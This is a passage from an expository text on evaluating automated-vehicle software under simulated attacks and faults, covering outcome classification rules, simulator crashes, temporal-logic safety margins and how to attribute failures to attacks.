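*PASS* (2022), a paper by Hu, Shen and colleagues on a platform for system-level tests in simulation, argues that component errors need not affect the driving. The car may still be too far from a missed object for the error to matter, or later software may compensate. For example, a tracker keeps an object in memory through several images in which the detector misses it. Of the 23 papers *PASS* surveyed on attacks against camera-based detection, 20 measured only the effect on the component. *SoK* (2022), a broader survey of security research on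 AI in driving, found that 25.4% of the works it covered included system-level evaluation.

Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a competition where teams designed patterns for the side of a simulated truck to make a car's software miss the truck and crash into it. One pattern fooled the detector more than 60% of the time, but the tracker kept track of the truck and the car did not crash. This may be because long runs of misses are rare. If the tracker drops an object only after ten misses in a row, and each picture has an independent 60% chance of a miss, the chance that any ten consecutive pictures are all misses is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real misses tend to cluster, because a pattern that works from one angle usually works in the next picture too, so long runs are more likely than this calculation implies. A few teams did cause crashes.

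Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five combinations of a known stop-sign attack and a detector. They filmed real signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often the detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. Then they removed detections at the same rates in a simulator. The most effective attack had an average success rate of 71.2%. Yet no car passed the stop line in ten runs at each of three speeds for any of the five combinations. (With 30 runs per combination, a violation rate of up to about 10% is still possible.)

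Wang and colleagues explain that the attacks worked poorly at the distances where the car had to decide to brake. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and under one of the attacks the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of pictures taken between 15 and 20 metres away. The tracker had already registered the sign by the time the car had to brake.

Their measurements also show why a component needs its own golden run. The 71.2% miss rate under attack is an average over the nine distance ranges. Averaged the same way, the detector's miss rate for the unaltered sign was 66.4%, mainly because it never found the sign from more than 20 metres away. The attack therefore added only about 5 percentage points to the miss rate.

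An average can also combine errors with opposite effects. Nascimento and colleagues found that the odds of a collision were 6.09 times those in the golden run when the injected error made the car miss or falsely detect the first crossing vehicle, but 0.24 times when the error concerned the third. A count of detection errors would not distinguish the two cases. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that there is still little research on why some attacks on a component fail to affect the driving.

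AVFI, a fault injector by Jha and colleagues, was an early tool that measured the driving itself. It runs in the CARLA simulator and reports the share of journeys completed in time, along with traffic violations and accidents per kilometre. At 15 frames per second, delaying the software's commands by 30 frames, or 2 seconds, greatly increased violations per kilometre.

Rates per kilometre make journeys of different lengths comparable, but they can be misleading when an attack changes the distance driven. A car that crashes after 100 metres has 10 accidents per kilometre, while one that crashes after a kilometre has 1, although each crashed once. A car that never moves commits no violations and covers no distance, so its rate is undefined. The share of completed journeys helps to reveal such cases.

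CarFASE, a later tool, tests openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver assistance program. *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (2025) describes a CarFASE test in which brightening the camera image made the car keep its lane less well. A natural measure of such an effect is the car's distance from the lane centre, compared between the attacked and golden runs at the same road position, because it does not depend on whether the attacked car got there early or late.

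The same 2025 paper reports a campaign on Autoware, an open-source driving program, in CARLA. The researchers disturbed five kinds of sensor data by cutting off the data or adding severe noise. Each fault began when the car reached one of five places on an urban route, such as a stop sign or a pedestrian crossing, and lasted until the end of the run. Starting each fault by place meant that a car running slightly late still met it in the same road situation. The campaign had 50 runs with faults and 25 golden runs, in which the injector added only normal sensor noise. The car completed every golden run without incident.

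| Sensor data | Data cut off | Severe noise |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Completed | Completed |
| Acceleration | Completed | Completed |
| Orientation | Completed | Completed |
| Rate of turn (gyroscope) | Completed | Erratic driving, with collisions, lane departures and timeouts |
| Laser scanner (LiDAR) | Collisions | Car stopped and timed out |

The car completed the route even under the severe noise in the satellite position, which had a standard deviation of 0.0002 degrees, or roughly 20 metres. Autoware located the car mainly by matching laser scans to a map, so the satellite data had little influence. The researchers warn that satellite positioning may matter more on open motorways, which have fewer features to match.

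The amount of lost data did not predict the harm. Without any gyroscope data, the car drove normally because the software ignored the missing readings and relied on the laser scanner. When the gyroscope data was noisy, the software kept using the false readings and the car swerved. The laser scanner showed the opposite pattern, which only a system-level test could have revealed. Noise made the car stop, while a complete loss of data left it driving until it hit something.

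The "Completed" entries don't show how close a car came to a collision. The researchers gave each run one of four labels, and a run counted as OK if the car finished the route without a collision, a lane departure or a timeout. In the braking example, a car that stopped 2 metres from the obstacle and then finished its route would get the same label as one that stopped 12 metres away. Comparing the smallest gaps in these runs with those in the golden runs would show whether the faults reduced the car's safety margin.

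## Sorting attacked runs into outcome classes

A campaign can produce thousands of attacked runs, each with several measures of deviation. Testers summarise the runs by sorting them into a few outcome classes, such as negligible or severe, and counting the runs in each. The counts depend on the sorting rules as well as on the attacks.

### The delay and denial-of-service campaigns

Malik and colleagues used the delay campaign described earlier to demonstrate their ComFASE tool. Each of the platoon's four identical cars is 4 metres long and can accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² and brake at up to 9 m/s². The attack start times cover only one five-second wave in the leader's speed because the later waves are the same.

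The attack delays every message to and from car 2, the one directly behind the leader. To model it, the team raised one number in the radio simulator, the time a signal takes to travel between cars, from about a microsecond to between 0.2 and 3.0 seconds. In a long attack with a 2-second delay, car 2 receives nothing new for two seconds, then gets every message two seconds late. Malik calls the method an engineering approximation, because it reproduces the lateness of the messages but not how an attacker would intercept and resend them.

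The team made 11,250 delay runs, one for each combination of 25 start times, 15 delays and 30 durations. They also made 25 runs, one for each start time, to simulate a denial of service, in which car 2 loses radio contact for the rest of the run. They did this by setting the delay to 60 seconds, so that no delayed message could arrive before the run ended.

### The rules, applied to four runs

The team sorted the runs by collisions and by the hardest braking of any car.

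| Class | Rule |
|---|---|
| Non-effective | All speed profiles are identical to those in the golden run |
| Negligible | Some car behaves differently, but no car brakes harder than 1.53 m/s² |
| Benign | The hardest braking is above 1.53 and up to 5 m/s² |
| Severe | The hardest braking is above 5 and up to 8 m/s², or cars collide |

The lowest limit, 1.53 m/s², is the hardest braking in the golden run. The team took 5 m/s² as the limit of comfortable braking and treated anything harder as emergency braking. Each run is classed by its worst-affected car, so one car braking at 6 m/s² makes the whole run severe.

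Here are four invented runs:

| Run | Collision | Largest speed difference from the golden run | Hardest braking | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0 m/s | 1.53 m/s² | Non-effective |
| B | No | 0.3 m/s | 1.48 m/s² | Negligible |
| C | No | 2.1 m/s | 3.20 m/s² | Benign |
| D | Yes | 2.6 m/s | 1.40 m/s² | Severe |

1. Look for collisions. Run D has one, so it is severe, however gently the cars braked.
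2. Compare the speed profiles of the other three runs with the golden run. Those of run A match exactly, so it is non-effective.
3. Compare the hardest braking in runs B and C with the limits. Run B stays below 1.53 m/s² and is negligible. Run C lies between 1.53 and 5 m/s² and is benign.

The order matters. A tester who started with the braking limits would have called run D negligible.

### What the campaigns found

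Of the 11,250 delay runs, 5,923 (52.6%) were severe, 4,941 (43.9%) benign and 386 (3.4%) negligible. None was non-effective.

Every severe run involved a collision, so counting only collisions and ignoring the 5 m/s² limit would have given the same 5,923 severe runs.

Each attack duration had 375 runs. The number of severe runs hardly changed once the attack lasted longer than 4 seconds. All 386 negligible runs came from the 1,875 runs with attacks of 1 to 5 seconds.

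There were 750 runs for each delay. The number of severe runs rose with the delay up to about 2.2 seconds, then levelled off, and it stayed level in extra trials with delays of up to 5 seconds. This may be partly because the leader's speed follows a wave that repeats every 5 seconds. With a delay of 2.5 seconds, half a wave, car 2 receives messages that the leader is speeding up while the leader is slowing down. A delay of 5 seconds would bring the messages back into step with the leader, but car 2 would first go 5 seconds without a new message, which may be long enough for a collision.

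Severity also depended on when the attack started. Each start time had 450 runs, and most of them were severe if the attack began while the platoon was accelerating hard.

The overall figure of 52.6% depends on the mix of attacks, so it is not the probability that a delay attack causes a collision. Long attacks raised the figure, since 25 of the 30 durations were longer than 5 seconds.

The traffic simulator also records the *collider*, the car that runs into the one ahead. In the delay runs, car 2 was the collider in 65.4% of the collisions, car 3 in 18.1% and car 4 in 16.5%. Cars 3 and 4, which the attack did not directly target, were together the colliders in about a third of the collisions.

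All 25 denial-of-service runs ended in a collision, and which vehicle hit another depended on when the attack started. The phases in the table come from the later jamming study by Malik and colleagues, which used the same wave.

| Attack starts | Platoon at that moment | Collider | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.0 to 17.4 s | Speeding up | Car 2 | 3 |
| 17.6 to 19.4 s | Slowing down | Car 3 | 10 |
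| 19.6 to 20.0 s | Slowing down | Car 4 | 3 |
| 20.2 to 21.8 s | Speeding up | Car 2 | 9 |

Car 2 was the collider whenever the attack began while the platoon was speeding up, and never when the platoon was slowing down. This is consistent with a controller that keeps acting on the last message it received. If car 2 loses contact while speeding up, it keeps accelerating towards the leader, whereas if it loses contact while slowing down, it falls back towards car 3, which no longer receives car 2's messages. The reason car 4 was the collider in three of the runs is less clear.

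These patterns are invisible in the class counts, because all 25 runs are simply severe.

### Why the rules use braking

*Analyses of Rear-End Crashes and Near-Crashes* (Lee, Llaneras and colleagues, 2007) examined how human drivers in the United States came into conflict with the cars around them. Maleki and Sangchoolie cite it for the finding that at least 83% of rear-end crashes happen because the car ahead slows down or stops, so they sorted their SUFI runs by deceleration. Malik and colleagues refer to the same work. According to the later jamming study, unusual acceleration can also be a sign that the controller is no longer working properly.

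The 83% figure is a good reason to record braking, since a car that brakes suddenly endangers the one behind, but a weaker reason to rely on braking alone. It describes what the car ahead did before a crash, while many platoon collisions involve a following car that brakes too late or too little. The data also come from a study of human drivers meant to improve brake lights, and cars that follow each other at 5 metres and coordinate by radio may crash in other ways.

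Other researchers have graded attacks by changes in speed or in the distance between cars. Malik plans to extend the classes so that results can be compared with theirs.

### The lowest limit depends on the scenario

The SUFI tests, which simulated a blocked overtaking manoeuvre on a motorway, used almost the same classes. However, the hardest braking in their golden run was 0.78 m/s², so the limit between negligible and benign was 0.78 m/s² instead of 1.53 m/s². A run whose hardest braking is 1.2 m/s² is therefore benign in the SUFI tests but negligible in the ComFASE campaign.

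Each label is correct by its own rules. Braking at 1.2 m/s² is harder than any braking in the SUFI scenario's golden run, but the platoon brakes harder than that in every wave. A tester who compares the share of negligible runs in the two campaigns could therefore wrongly conclude that one system copes better. The tester can avoid this by also reporting the change from the golden run, which is +0.42 m/s² in the SUFI scenario and −0.33 m/s² for the platoon.

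A single limit for all the cars can also hide a change in one of them. Suppose the leader brakes hardest in the golden run, at 1.53 m/s², and car 4 brakes at no more than 1.2 m/s². If an attack makes car 4 brake at 1.5 m/s², the run still counts as negligible, although car 4 now brakes 25% harder. Comparing each car with its own maximum in the golden run would reveal the change.

The golden and attacked maxima must also cover the same period. The SUFI figure of 0.78 m/s² covers only the 10 seconds in which faults could begin. If the golden run contained harder braking later, and the tester searched the whole attacked run for its maximum, the tester could class a negligible run as benign because of ordinary braking. Measuring both maxima from the attack start time to the end of the run is safest.

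### Exact matches need a simulator that repeats exactly

A run is non-effective only if its speed profiles are identical to those in the golden run. This rule works if the simulator produces the same log every time a run is repeated. In one set of SUFI tests, 1,220 of 1,280 runs with a single flipped bit were non-effective, so the rule can identify harmless faults in SUMO.

In a simulator that varies between runs, as CARLA often does, even an attack of zero strength would rarely match the golden run exactly. The non-effective class would be almost empty, and harmless runs would be classed as negligible or worse. The tester should then replace "identical" with "within the tolerance" and calculate the tolerance from repeated golden runs. Classing a run as non-effective then means only that the tester could not detect an effect.

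The outcome class can also depend on which signal is compared. The ComFASE rules compare speed profiles, while the later jamming study compares deceleration profiles. The two comparisons should agree on unrounded data, because cars that start at the same speed and always accelerate equally stay at the same speed, but they can disagree when the data are rounded. If a log rounds acceleration to two decimal places, a difference of 0.004 m/s² can disappear, even though it changes the speed by 0.04 m/s over 10 seconds.

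### Some runs fit no class

The cars in the ComFASE campaign can brake at 9 m/s², but the severe class only covers braking up to 8 m/s². If a car brakes at 8.5 m/s² and avoids a collision, its run fits none of the four classes. The delay campaign had no such runs, since every severe run involved a collision and the class counts add up to 11,250. A controller that brakes hard to avoid collisions could easily produce them. The later jamming study removed the upper limit, so any braking above 5 m/s² counts as severe.

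The SUFI rules define severe runs by braking alone, because Maleki and Sangchoolie observed that every collision in their tests began with emergency braking. In the jamming study, however, the P1 platoon controller had many collisions but no emergency braking, so the SUFI rules could have labelled some of those collisions benign or even negligible.

The limits also depend on the type of vehicle. The SUFI paper took its limit of 5 m/s² from SUMO's default settings. SUMO's *Vehicle Type Parameter Defaults* now gives 4.5 m/s² as convenient braking for a passenger car and 9 m/s² as emergency braking. A run in which braking peaks at 4.7 m/s² is benign under the older limit and severe under the newer one. For lorries, the values are 4 and 7 m/s², and for motorcycles both are 10 m/s². In mixed traffic, a single limit of 5 m/s² would class a run as severe because of a motorcycle's convenient braking,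 so each type of vehicle needs its own limit.

### Late braking can look negligible

Peak deceleration measures how hard a car brakes but not when. In the earlier example, the attacked car brakes half a second late and stops 2 metres from an obstacle instead of 12, but it brakes no harder than the golden car, so the ComFASE rules would classify this run as negligible.

With 4 metres less room, the attacked car hit the obstacle, which would make the run severe. The same delay can therefore be classed as negligible or severe, but never in between, depending on how much room the car had. If the rules also included the smallest gap, the near miss would get a class that reflects the lost distance.

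### Collisions need a class of their own

The severe class includes both collisions and emergency braking that prevented a collision. Counting severe runs instead of collisions can therefore change which system looks safer. In the later jamming study, a controller called Flatbed had more severe runs than P1 (1,764 compared with 1,475) but fewer collisions (1,238 compared with 1,475).

A collision also makes some of the other measures meaningless. *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a simulated attack that began after 60 seconds and held two neighbouring cars in a platoon at a fixed speed. Cars collided at 75.8 seconds in the petrol or diesel platoon and at 80.23 seconds in the electric one. The researchers left out the average deviations during and after the attack because the collisions had made them uninterpretable.

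If the golden run contains collisions, the presence of a collision cannot define an outcome class. In the traffic study by Gaber and colleagues, the attack-free run had 66 collisions and the ten attacked runs had between 60 and 105 each. A rule that classes every run with a collision as severe would put all 11 runs, including the golden run, in the same class. One possible cause of the collisions is that the team switched off SUMO's check for a safe following speed in some cars while those cars were obeying commands from the software under test. In a scenario like this, the tester has to compare the number of collisions in each attacked run with the number in the golden run.

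A simple precaution is to sort the golden run first, using the same rules as for the attacked runs. If it does not fall into the non-effective class, the rules or the scenario need to change.

### When the simulator crashes

Some faults in the SUFI tests crashed the simulator itself. Maleki and Sangchoolie put these runs in a separate class called "crash" (car crashes were in the severe class).

The crashes came from flipped bits in the setting that controls how eagerly a car changes lane. Its default value is 1.0, usually stored as 64 bits. Flipping most of them changes the value only slightly, but flipping the second-highest bit turns 1.0 into infinity, which SUMO cannot accept. The team flipped each bit at 20 different times, and 20 of the resulting 1,280 runs crashed the simulator. Over the whole study, the simulator crashed in 1,702 of 283,840 runs, or 0.6%.

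It would be wrong to count these runs as safe. The log of a crashed simulation may contain no collision or hard braking only because it ends early, and a program that applied the rules automatically could label the run negligible. In this case the true outcome might well be severe, because an infinite value would reduce the gap the car requires to zero, and large but finite values led to severe outcomes in about 65% of runs in other SUFI tests.

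Dropping the crashed runs is also misleading, because it removes the most extreme value from the campaign without telling the reader. The tester can't assume that all the crashed runs would have been severe either, since real driving software might reject an infinite value and continue safely.

As with the crashed runs in the hallucination study, it is best to report these runs separately and give the severe share as a range, calculated by counting first none and then all of them as severe.

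| SUFI test | Runs | Severe | Simulator crashes | Possible severe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit | 1,280 | 26 | 20 | 2.0% to 3.6% |
| Two flipped bits | 2,000 | 74 | 54 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| One flipped bit, then slow reactions in the following car 7 s later | 11,200 | 0 | 175 | 0% to 1.6% |

(The first two rows are for faults that lasted until the end of the run, with the car's cooperation switched on.)

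The last row shows why the crashed runs matter even when they are rare. Without them, the test would seem to have found no severe outcomes in more than 11,000 runs.

The tester should repeat each crashed run with the same settings. If the simulator finishes normally the second time, a computer problem such as a lack of memory probably caused the first crash, and the new run can replace the old one. If it crashes again, the injected value probably caused the crashes. The run then has no result until the tester finds out how the real software treats such a value and makes the simulation do the same.

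### Rules for a sound scheme

The following version closes the gaps described above. It assumes that the golden run has no collisions, and the 3-metre limit is only an example.

```
if any cars collide:
    class = collision
else if the simulation stopped early:
    class = simulator crash
else if all deviations <= tolerance:
    class = non-effective
else if braking <= golden maximum and smallest gap >= 3 m:
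    class = negligible
else if braking <= 5 m/s² and smallest gap >= 3 m:
    class = benign
else:
    class = severe without collision
```

Every run gets a class because the last line covers every run that the earlier lines do not, including a car that brakes at 8.5 m/s² and the late-braking car that stops 2 metres from the obstacle. It is sensible to make this last class a serious one. If a faulty log contains no valid braking value, the comparisons with the limits fail and the run is classed as severe, so someone is likely to look at it. The fault could go unnoticed if the last class were negligible.

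The class counts must add up to the number of planned runs, and the tester should report every class, even an empty one. For the Ploeg controller, the jamming study reports 2,840 benign, 711 negligible and 9 severe runs, which add up to 3,560 of 3,575. The other 15 were presumably non-effective, but the study doesn't report their class.

Checking the conditions in a fixed order gives each run only one class, the first that fits. Under the original ComFASE wording, a run with a collision and peak braking of 3 m/s² meets the rules for both benign and severe. A run in which the simulator crashes after a collision, for example, counts as a collision, because the log already contains one.

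The tester should set the limits before the campaign. Setting the lowest limit requires the golden run, but the tester should set the others before seeing any attacked runs. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to choose a limit that gives a more striking or more reassuring result. If many runs peak between 4.5 and 5 m/s², moving the limit from one value to the other greatly changes the number of severe runs, even though the cars drove the same way. A tester who later finds a mistake in the rules can correct it, but should then sort all the runs again and report both sets of counts.

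**The results include each run's raw measures alongside its class.** These are the hardest braking of each car before any impact, the smallest gap, the largest deviation, and the time, speed and collider of any collision. Other researchers can use them to apply their own limits or to compare the results with a campaign that used different limits.

In the SUFI comparison described earlier, switching off the ego vehicle's cooperation raised the number of severe runs from 2 to 1,980 out of 2,000. These counts don't show how much harder the braking became. The hardest braking in a typical run may have risen from 2 to 8 m/s², a large change, or from 4.9 to 5.1 m/s², which would hardly matter.

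Even an exact count of collisions can miss a difference between an attacked run and the golden run. In the study by Gaber and colleagues, false reports of vehicle size left the number of collisions at 66, the same as in the golden run, but the number of encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds rose from 794 to 861.

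## Deciding whether a deviation is dangerous

The outcome classes combine two judgements. A tester can call a run non-effective only after comparing it with the golden run, but needs no golden run to see that two cars have collided. Separating the judgements gives four cases:

| | Meets the safety requirement | Breaks the safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **No deviation** | The attack corrupts satellite positions that the car doesn't use, so it drives as before. | The car follows a lorry at 30 m/s with a gap of 1 metre, with or without the attack. |
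| **Deviation** | A false message makes the car slow down and leave a longer gap. | The car brakes late and stops 2 metres from an obstacle instead of 12, although it must stay 3 metres away. |

Comparing the attacked run with the golden run shows whether the attack changed anything, and checking the requirement shows whether the driving was safe. A tester who only compared the runs would flag the car that slowed down safely and miss the one that tailgated the lorry in both runs. If they only checked the requirement, they would wrongly blame the attack for the tailgating.

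### When a large deviation is the right response

Some vehicles should react strongly to an attack. Malik, Aramrattana and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-based Evaluation of a Remotely Operated Road Vehicle*, tested software from the company Roboauto that lets a person drive a vehicle remotely. The driver's station sends commands by radio and receives video from the vehicle.

Malik's thesis describes the vehicle's two safety mechanisms. When the communication delay exceeds 150 ms, the vehicle brakes fully until the delay returns to normal. After 1,500 ms without communication, it stops safely and ends the connection. VALU3S's *UC2_R_2* requires the vehicle to stop if the gap between driving commands is greater than 150 ms.

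The team used software-in-the-loop tests, in which Roboauto's real control software drove a simulated vehicle over a simulated WiFi link. They made 1,680 runs with delayed messages and 23 with a denial of service, and sorted the runs by the vehicle's speed profile.

| Class | Approximate share of the delay runs |
|---|---|
| Normal | 16% |
| Speed deviation (minor) | 7% |
| Safe braking | 31% |
| Disconnection | 45% |

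Delays below 150 ms had no effect. Delays between 350 and 1,500 ms typically led to safe braking, and longer delays to disconnection. All 23 denial-of-service runs ended in disconnection within about three seconds after the attack began.

The vehicle braked or disconnected in about three quarters of the delay runs, as the requirement demands. A tester who ranked the runs by deviation would still put these at the top, and the braking limits from the platoon tests would probably class full braking as severe. A vehicle that ignored a one-second delay and drove exactly as in the golden run would be the dangerous outcome.

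The class alone therefore doesn't show whether a safety mechanism worked. Disconnection is correct after two seconds of silence but wrong under a delay of 100 ms, so the tester must compare each run's class with the response required for that attack. Malik and colleagues found that the mechanisms behaved correctly in the vast majority of runs but triggered too early or too late in a few. At 50 km/h, every 100 ms of lateness adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance.

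Malik attributes these errors to processing time or to brief spikes in delay that the simulation environment introduced, so the control software may not be the cause. Roboauto's software runs in real time, while the network simulator runs much faster. If the simulator gets through a 200 ms delay in 100 ms of real time, the software measures only 100 ms and correctly doesn't brake, but the log makes it look as if the safety mechanism failed. Heavy network traffic also disrupted the timing and could make the software time out too soon.

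To reduce the mismatch, the team measured how simulated time corresponded to real time and adjusted the simulation to fit. Results for delays close to 150 ms should still be treated with caution, because a small timing error can change the verdict. A tester can reduce this uncertainty by logging both the injected delay and the delay the vehicle's software measured.

The wording of the requirement can also change the verdict. *UC2_R_2* requires a stop when the gap is greater than 150 ms, but one of its test cases requires a stop at exactly 150 ms. In VALU3S's *UC2_Eval_SCP_1*, the connection should close after 500 ms without a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows the link is working. The thesis gives 1,500 ms for disconnection. If both figures describe the same mechanism, a vehicle that disconnects after one second misses the 500 ms limit but is too early for the 1,500 ms one.

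A gap between commands is also different from a delay. If every command starts to arrive 200 ms late, there is one long gap, and then commands arrive at the normal rate, each 200 ms old. A rule based on gaps would then let the vehicle resume driving on old commands, while a rule based on delay would keep it braking.

### Writing a requirement as a condition on the log

To check thousands of runs automatically, a tester needs to express each requirement as a precise condition. Many researchers use signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how recorded quantities change over time. The simplest statement, such as "the gap is at least 3 metres", compares a quantity with a limit at one moment. Adding "always" requires the statement to hold at every moment of a chosen period, and adding "eventually" requires it to hold at least once in that period.

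The same notation gives a margin of satisfaction, called *robustness*, which measures how comfortably a run meets a condition or how badly it breaks it. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a survey, credits the idea to Donzé and Maler (2010). For "the gap is at least 3 metres", the margin ρ is the gap minus 3. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026) gives the rules for building up longer conditions:

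ρ(not *A*) = −ρ(*A*)

ρ(*A* and *B*) = min{ ρ(*A*), ρ(*B*) }

ρ(always *A*) = the smallest value of ρ(*A*) during the period

For "eventually", the margin is the largest value instead of the smallest. The run meets the condition if the margin is positive and fails it if the margin is negative.

In the late-braking example, the requirement "the gap is always at least 3 metres" has a margin of 9 metres in the golden run and −1 metre in the attacked run. At 20 m/s, the car covers 9 metres in 0.45 seconds, so the attack's half-second delay is just long enough to violate the requirement.

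When conditions have different units, one margin may be smaller than another only because of its unit. Suppose the time to collision must also stay above 1.5 seconds, and it falls to 2.4 seconds in the golden run and 1.0 second in the attacked run. The golden run's margins are then 9 metres and 0.9 seconds. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 3 and 0.6, which can be compared, so the combined margin is 0.6. In the attacked run, both divided margins are −0.33.

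A margin based on the gap can't distinguish a gentle collision from a violent one, because the gap is zero in both. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for driving software, scores a collision between vehicles by the kinetic energy they lose. For a car that hits a fixed obstacle and stops dead, doubling the impact speed would quadruple such a score.

A condition that begins with "if" can hold just because the "if" part never applied. For example, "If the delay exceeds 150 ms, the vehicle brakes" holds in any golden run where the delay never exceeds 150 ms, even if the braking mechanism doesn't work. The tester should therefore also count how often the "if" part applied.

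### Choosing the requirements

In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues derived seven requirements from US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration standards. All seven requirements must always hold.

| What the vehicle must do | Condition | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in its lane | Distance to the edge of the lane above 0 | 2 |
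| Keep out of restricted areas | Distance to the area above 0 | 3 and 4 |
| Follow the car ahead safely | Time to collision above τ | 2 |
| Respond to static obstacles | Time to collision above τ | 3 and 4 |
| Respond to cars that cut in | Time to collision above τ | 3 and 4 |
| Respond to oncoming vehicles | Time to collision above τ | 3 and 4 |
| Respond to cyclists, pedestrians, animals and other moving objects | Time to collision above τ | 3 and 4 |

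The requirements depend on what the vehicle is supposed to do. A level 2 car helps with steering and speed while a human driver watches the road, and a level 4 car drives itself within a defined area. A collision with a static obstacle breaks one of the listed requirements for a level 4 car but not for a level 2 car.

The limit τ, a human driver's reaction time plus the time the vehicle needs to stop under full braking, can be too strict. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, can brake at 9 m/s² and has a driver who reacts in one second. It needs 2.2 seconds to stop under full braking, so τ is 3.2 seconds. But a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers half the distance it would at constant speed, so a time to collision of 1 + 1.1 = 2.1 seconds is enough to avoid a stationary obstacle. The golden car in the late-braking example, which starts to brake at a time to collision of 3.1 seconds,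 would violate the requirement even though it stops gently with room to spare.

The way a tester scores violations can also change which run counts as worse. Chang and colleagues define 19 requirements, including minimum distances to other vehicles. By default, they score a run by its largest shortfall in distance, but they also test a version that adds up all the shortfalls. Suppose the vehicle comes 2 metres too close at a single time step in one run, and half a metre too close at ten time steps in another. The first run is worse under the default score (2 against 0.5), but the second is worse under the sum (5 against 2).

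Sometimes a car has to break one requirement to meet another. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen onto the road in front of it. A tester who counted broken requirements would rate the swerve no better than staying in the lane and hitting the rider. Their method therefore ranks the requirements and gives the more important ones greater weight.

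### A platoon that breaks requirements without an attack

FORESEEN (2026), an Italian project on detecting attacks on automated vehicles, simulated a platoon of a leader and two followers in 96 runs without an attack and 1,056 with one. Among other things, the researchers checked whether the distance between two cars stayed "low or critically low" for a sustained period, and whether it stayed "critically low" for more than two seconds. The table gives the share of runs that met each condition, according to the cars' radar.

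| Attack | Leader to car 1, low | Leader to car 1, critical | Car 1 to car 2, low | Car 1 to car 2, critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 1.0% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Slowly varying error in car 1's sensor data | 37.5% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Constant amount added to car 1's acceleration command | 100% | 99.0% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Slowly varying error in the leader's sensor data | 100% | 100% | 45.3% | 0.5% |

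The distance between the leader and car 1 was low for a sustained period in 38 of the 96 runs without an attack. FORESEEN describes this as normal variation around the safety margins. If so, the low-distance limit is more useful as a warning than as a safety requirement. The critical-distance limit is much better at separating ordinary driving from most of these attacks.

The tester also has to choose which recorded distance to check. The platoon's controller used distances calculated from GPS positions, which some attacks falsified, but no attack altered the radar readings. When the attack added a slow error to car 1's data, the calculated distance from the leader to car 1 was critical in 92% of runs, but the radar distance was critical in none. Between cars 1 and 2, the radar distance was critical in every run and the calculated distance in none. A tester who relied on the falsified positions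 would have identified the wrong pair of cars as being in danger. Using the true positions from the simulator avoids this problem.

In one run, the attack started after about 60 seconds and the platoon broke the two-second limit on critical distance at 138.3 seconds. If the simulation had ended at 120 seconds, the run would have passed.

The researchers wanted to use these conditions to detect attacks, so a violation in a run without an attack was a false alarm. The distance from the leader to car 1 was low in 74% of attacked runs, and fewer than 5% of the alarms from this condition were false. But there were 11 attacked runs for every run without an attack, and with equal numbers of each, about 35% of the alarms would have been false. A violated condition by itself is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

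### Attributing a failure to the attack

A tester can attribute a failure to the attack if the attacked run breaks a requirement that its golden run met. In that case, the margin is positive in the golden run and negative in the attacked run.

| Golden run | Attacked run | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Meets it | Meets it | No failure, though the margin may have shrunk |
| Meets it | Breaks it | Attribute the failure to the attack |
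| Breaks it | Breaks it | The vehicle fails without the attack, which may still have made the failure worse |
| Breaks it | Meets it | The attack removed the failure |

The tester should apply the rule to each requirement separately. Otherwise, a golden run in which the car briefly touches a lane marking would count as a failure, and the tester could not attribute a later collision in the attacked run to the attack.

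If the simulator doesn't repeat exactly, a golden run that barely meets a requirement might violate it when rerun. The tester should therefore attribute a violation to the attack only if the margin has fallen below the golden run's by more than the tolerance for that margin.

A vehicle can have a defect even when the rule attributes its failure to the attack. For example, if the remotely driven vehicle ignored a one-second delay, the rule would attribute the failure to the attack because the golden run contains no such delay. The braking mechanism would still be at fault, and its developers would need to fix it.

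Overall shares are not enough to apply the rule. FORESEEN's percentages imply 96 runs for each attack on car 1. When the attack added a slow error to car 1's sensor data, the distance from the leader to car 1 was low in 36 runs, compared with 38 without an attack. If each attacked run has a matching golden run, the attack may have removed two failures and caused none, or removed all 38 and caused 36 new ones. Only comparing the runs pair by pair can show which happened.

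### When the golden run fails too

If both runs break the same requirement, the tester should first check when the failure occurred. A failure before the attack start time comes from the scenario or the vehicle. For later failures, the tester should check whether the two runs contain the same event. If the car passes a parked van too closely in the golden run and hits a pedestrian in the attacked run, both runs break a minimum-distance rule, but the collision is a new failure.

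If the event is the same in both runs, the margins show whether the attack made it worse. With a 3-metre limit, a car that comes within 2.5 metres in the golden run has a margin of −0.5 metres. If it comes within 0.5 metres in the attacked run, its margin is −2.5 metres. The golden run already violated the limit, but the attack removed 2 of the remaining 2.5 metres.

The next step depends on why the golden run failed. If the tester set up the scenario badly or chose an unreasonable limit, it is best to correct the mistake and repeat the campaign. If the vehicle is unsafe even without an attack, that result is worth reporting. If only some golden runs fail, as in the CARLA tests whose golden runs included collisions, the tester has to compare the failure rates of the golden and attacked runs.

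An attack can also remove a failure by luck. Suppose the car hits a van at a junction in the golden run. In the attacked run, the attack delays the car by half a second, so the van passes first and they don't collide. With another seed, the same delay could cause a collision. Removed failures therefore don't show that an attack is harmless, and the tester should report them separately instead of subtracting them from the new failures. They also suggest that the golden run's outcome depends on small differences in timing, so it is worth repeating the pair of runs with other seeds.

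### Incomplete requirements and poor references

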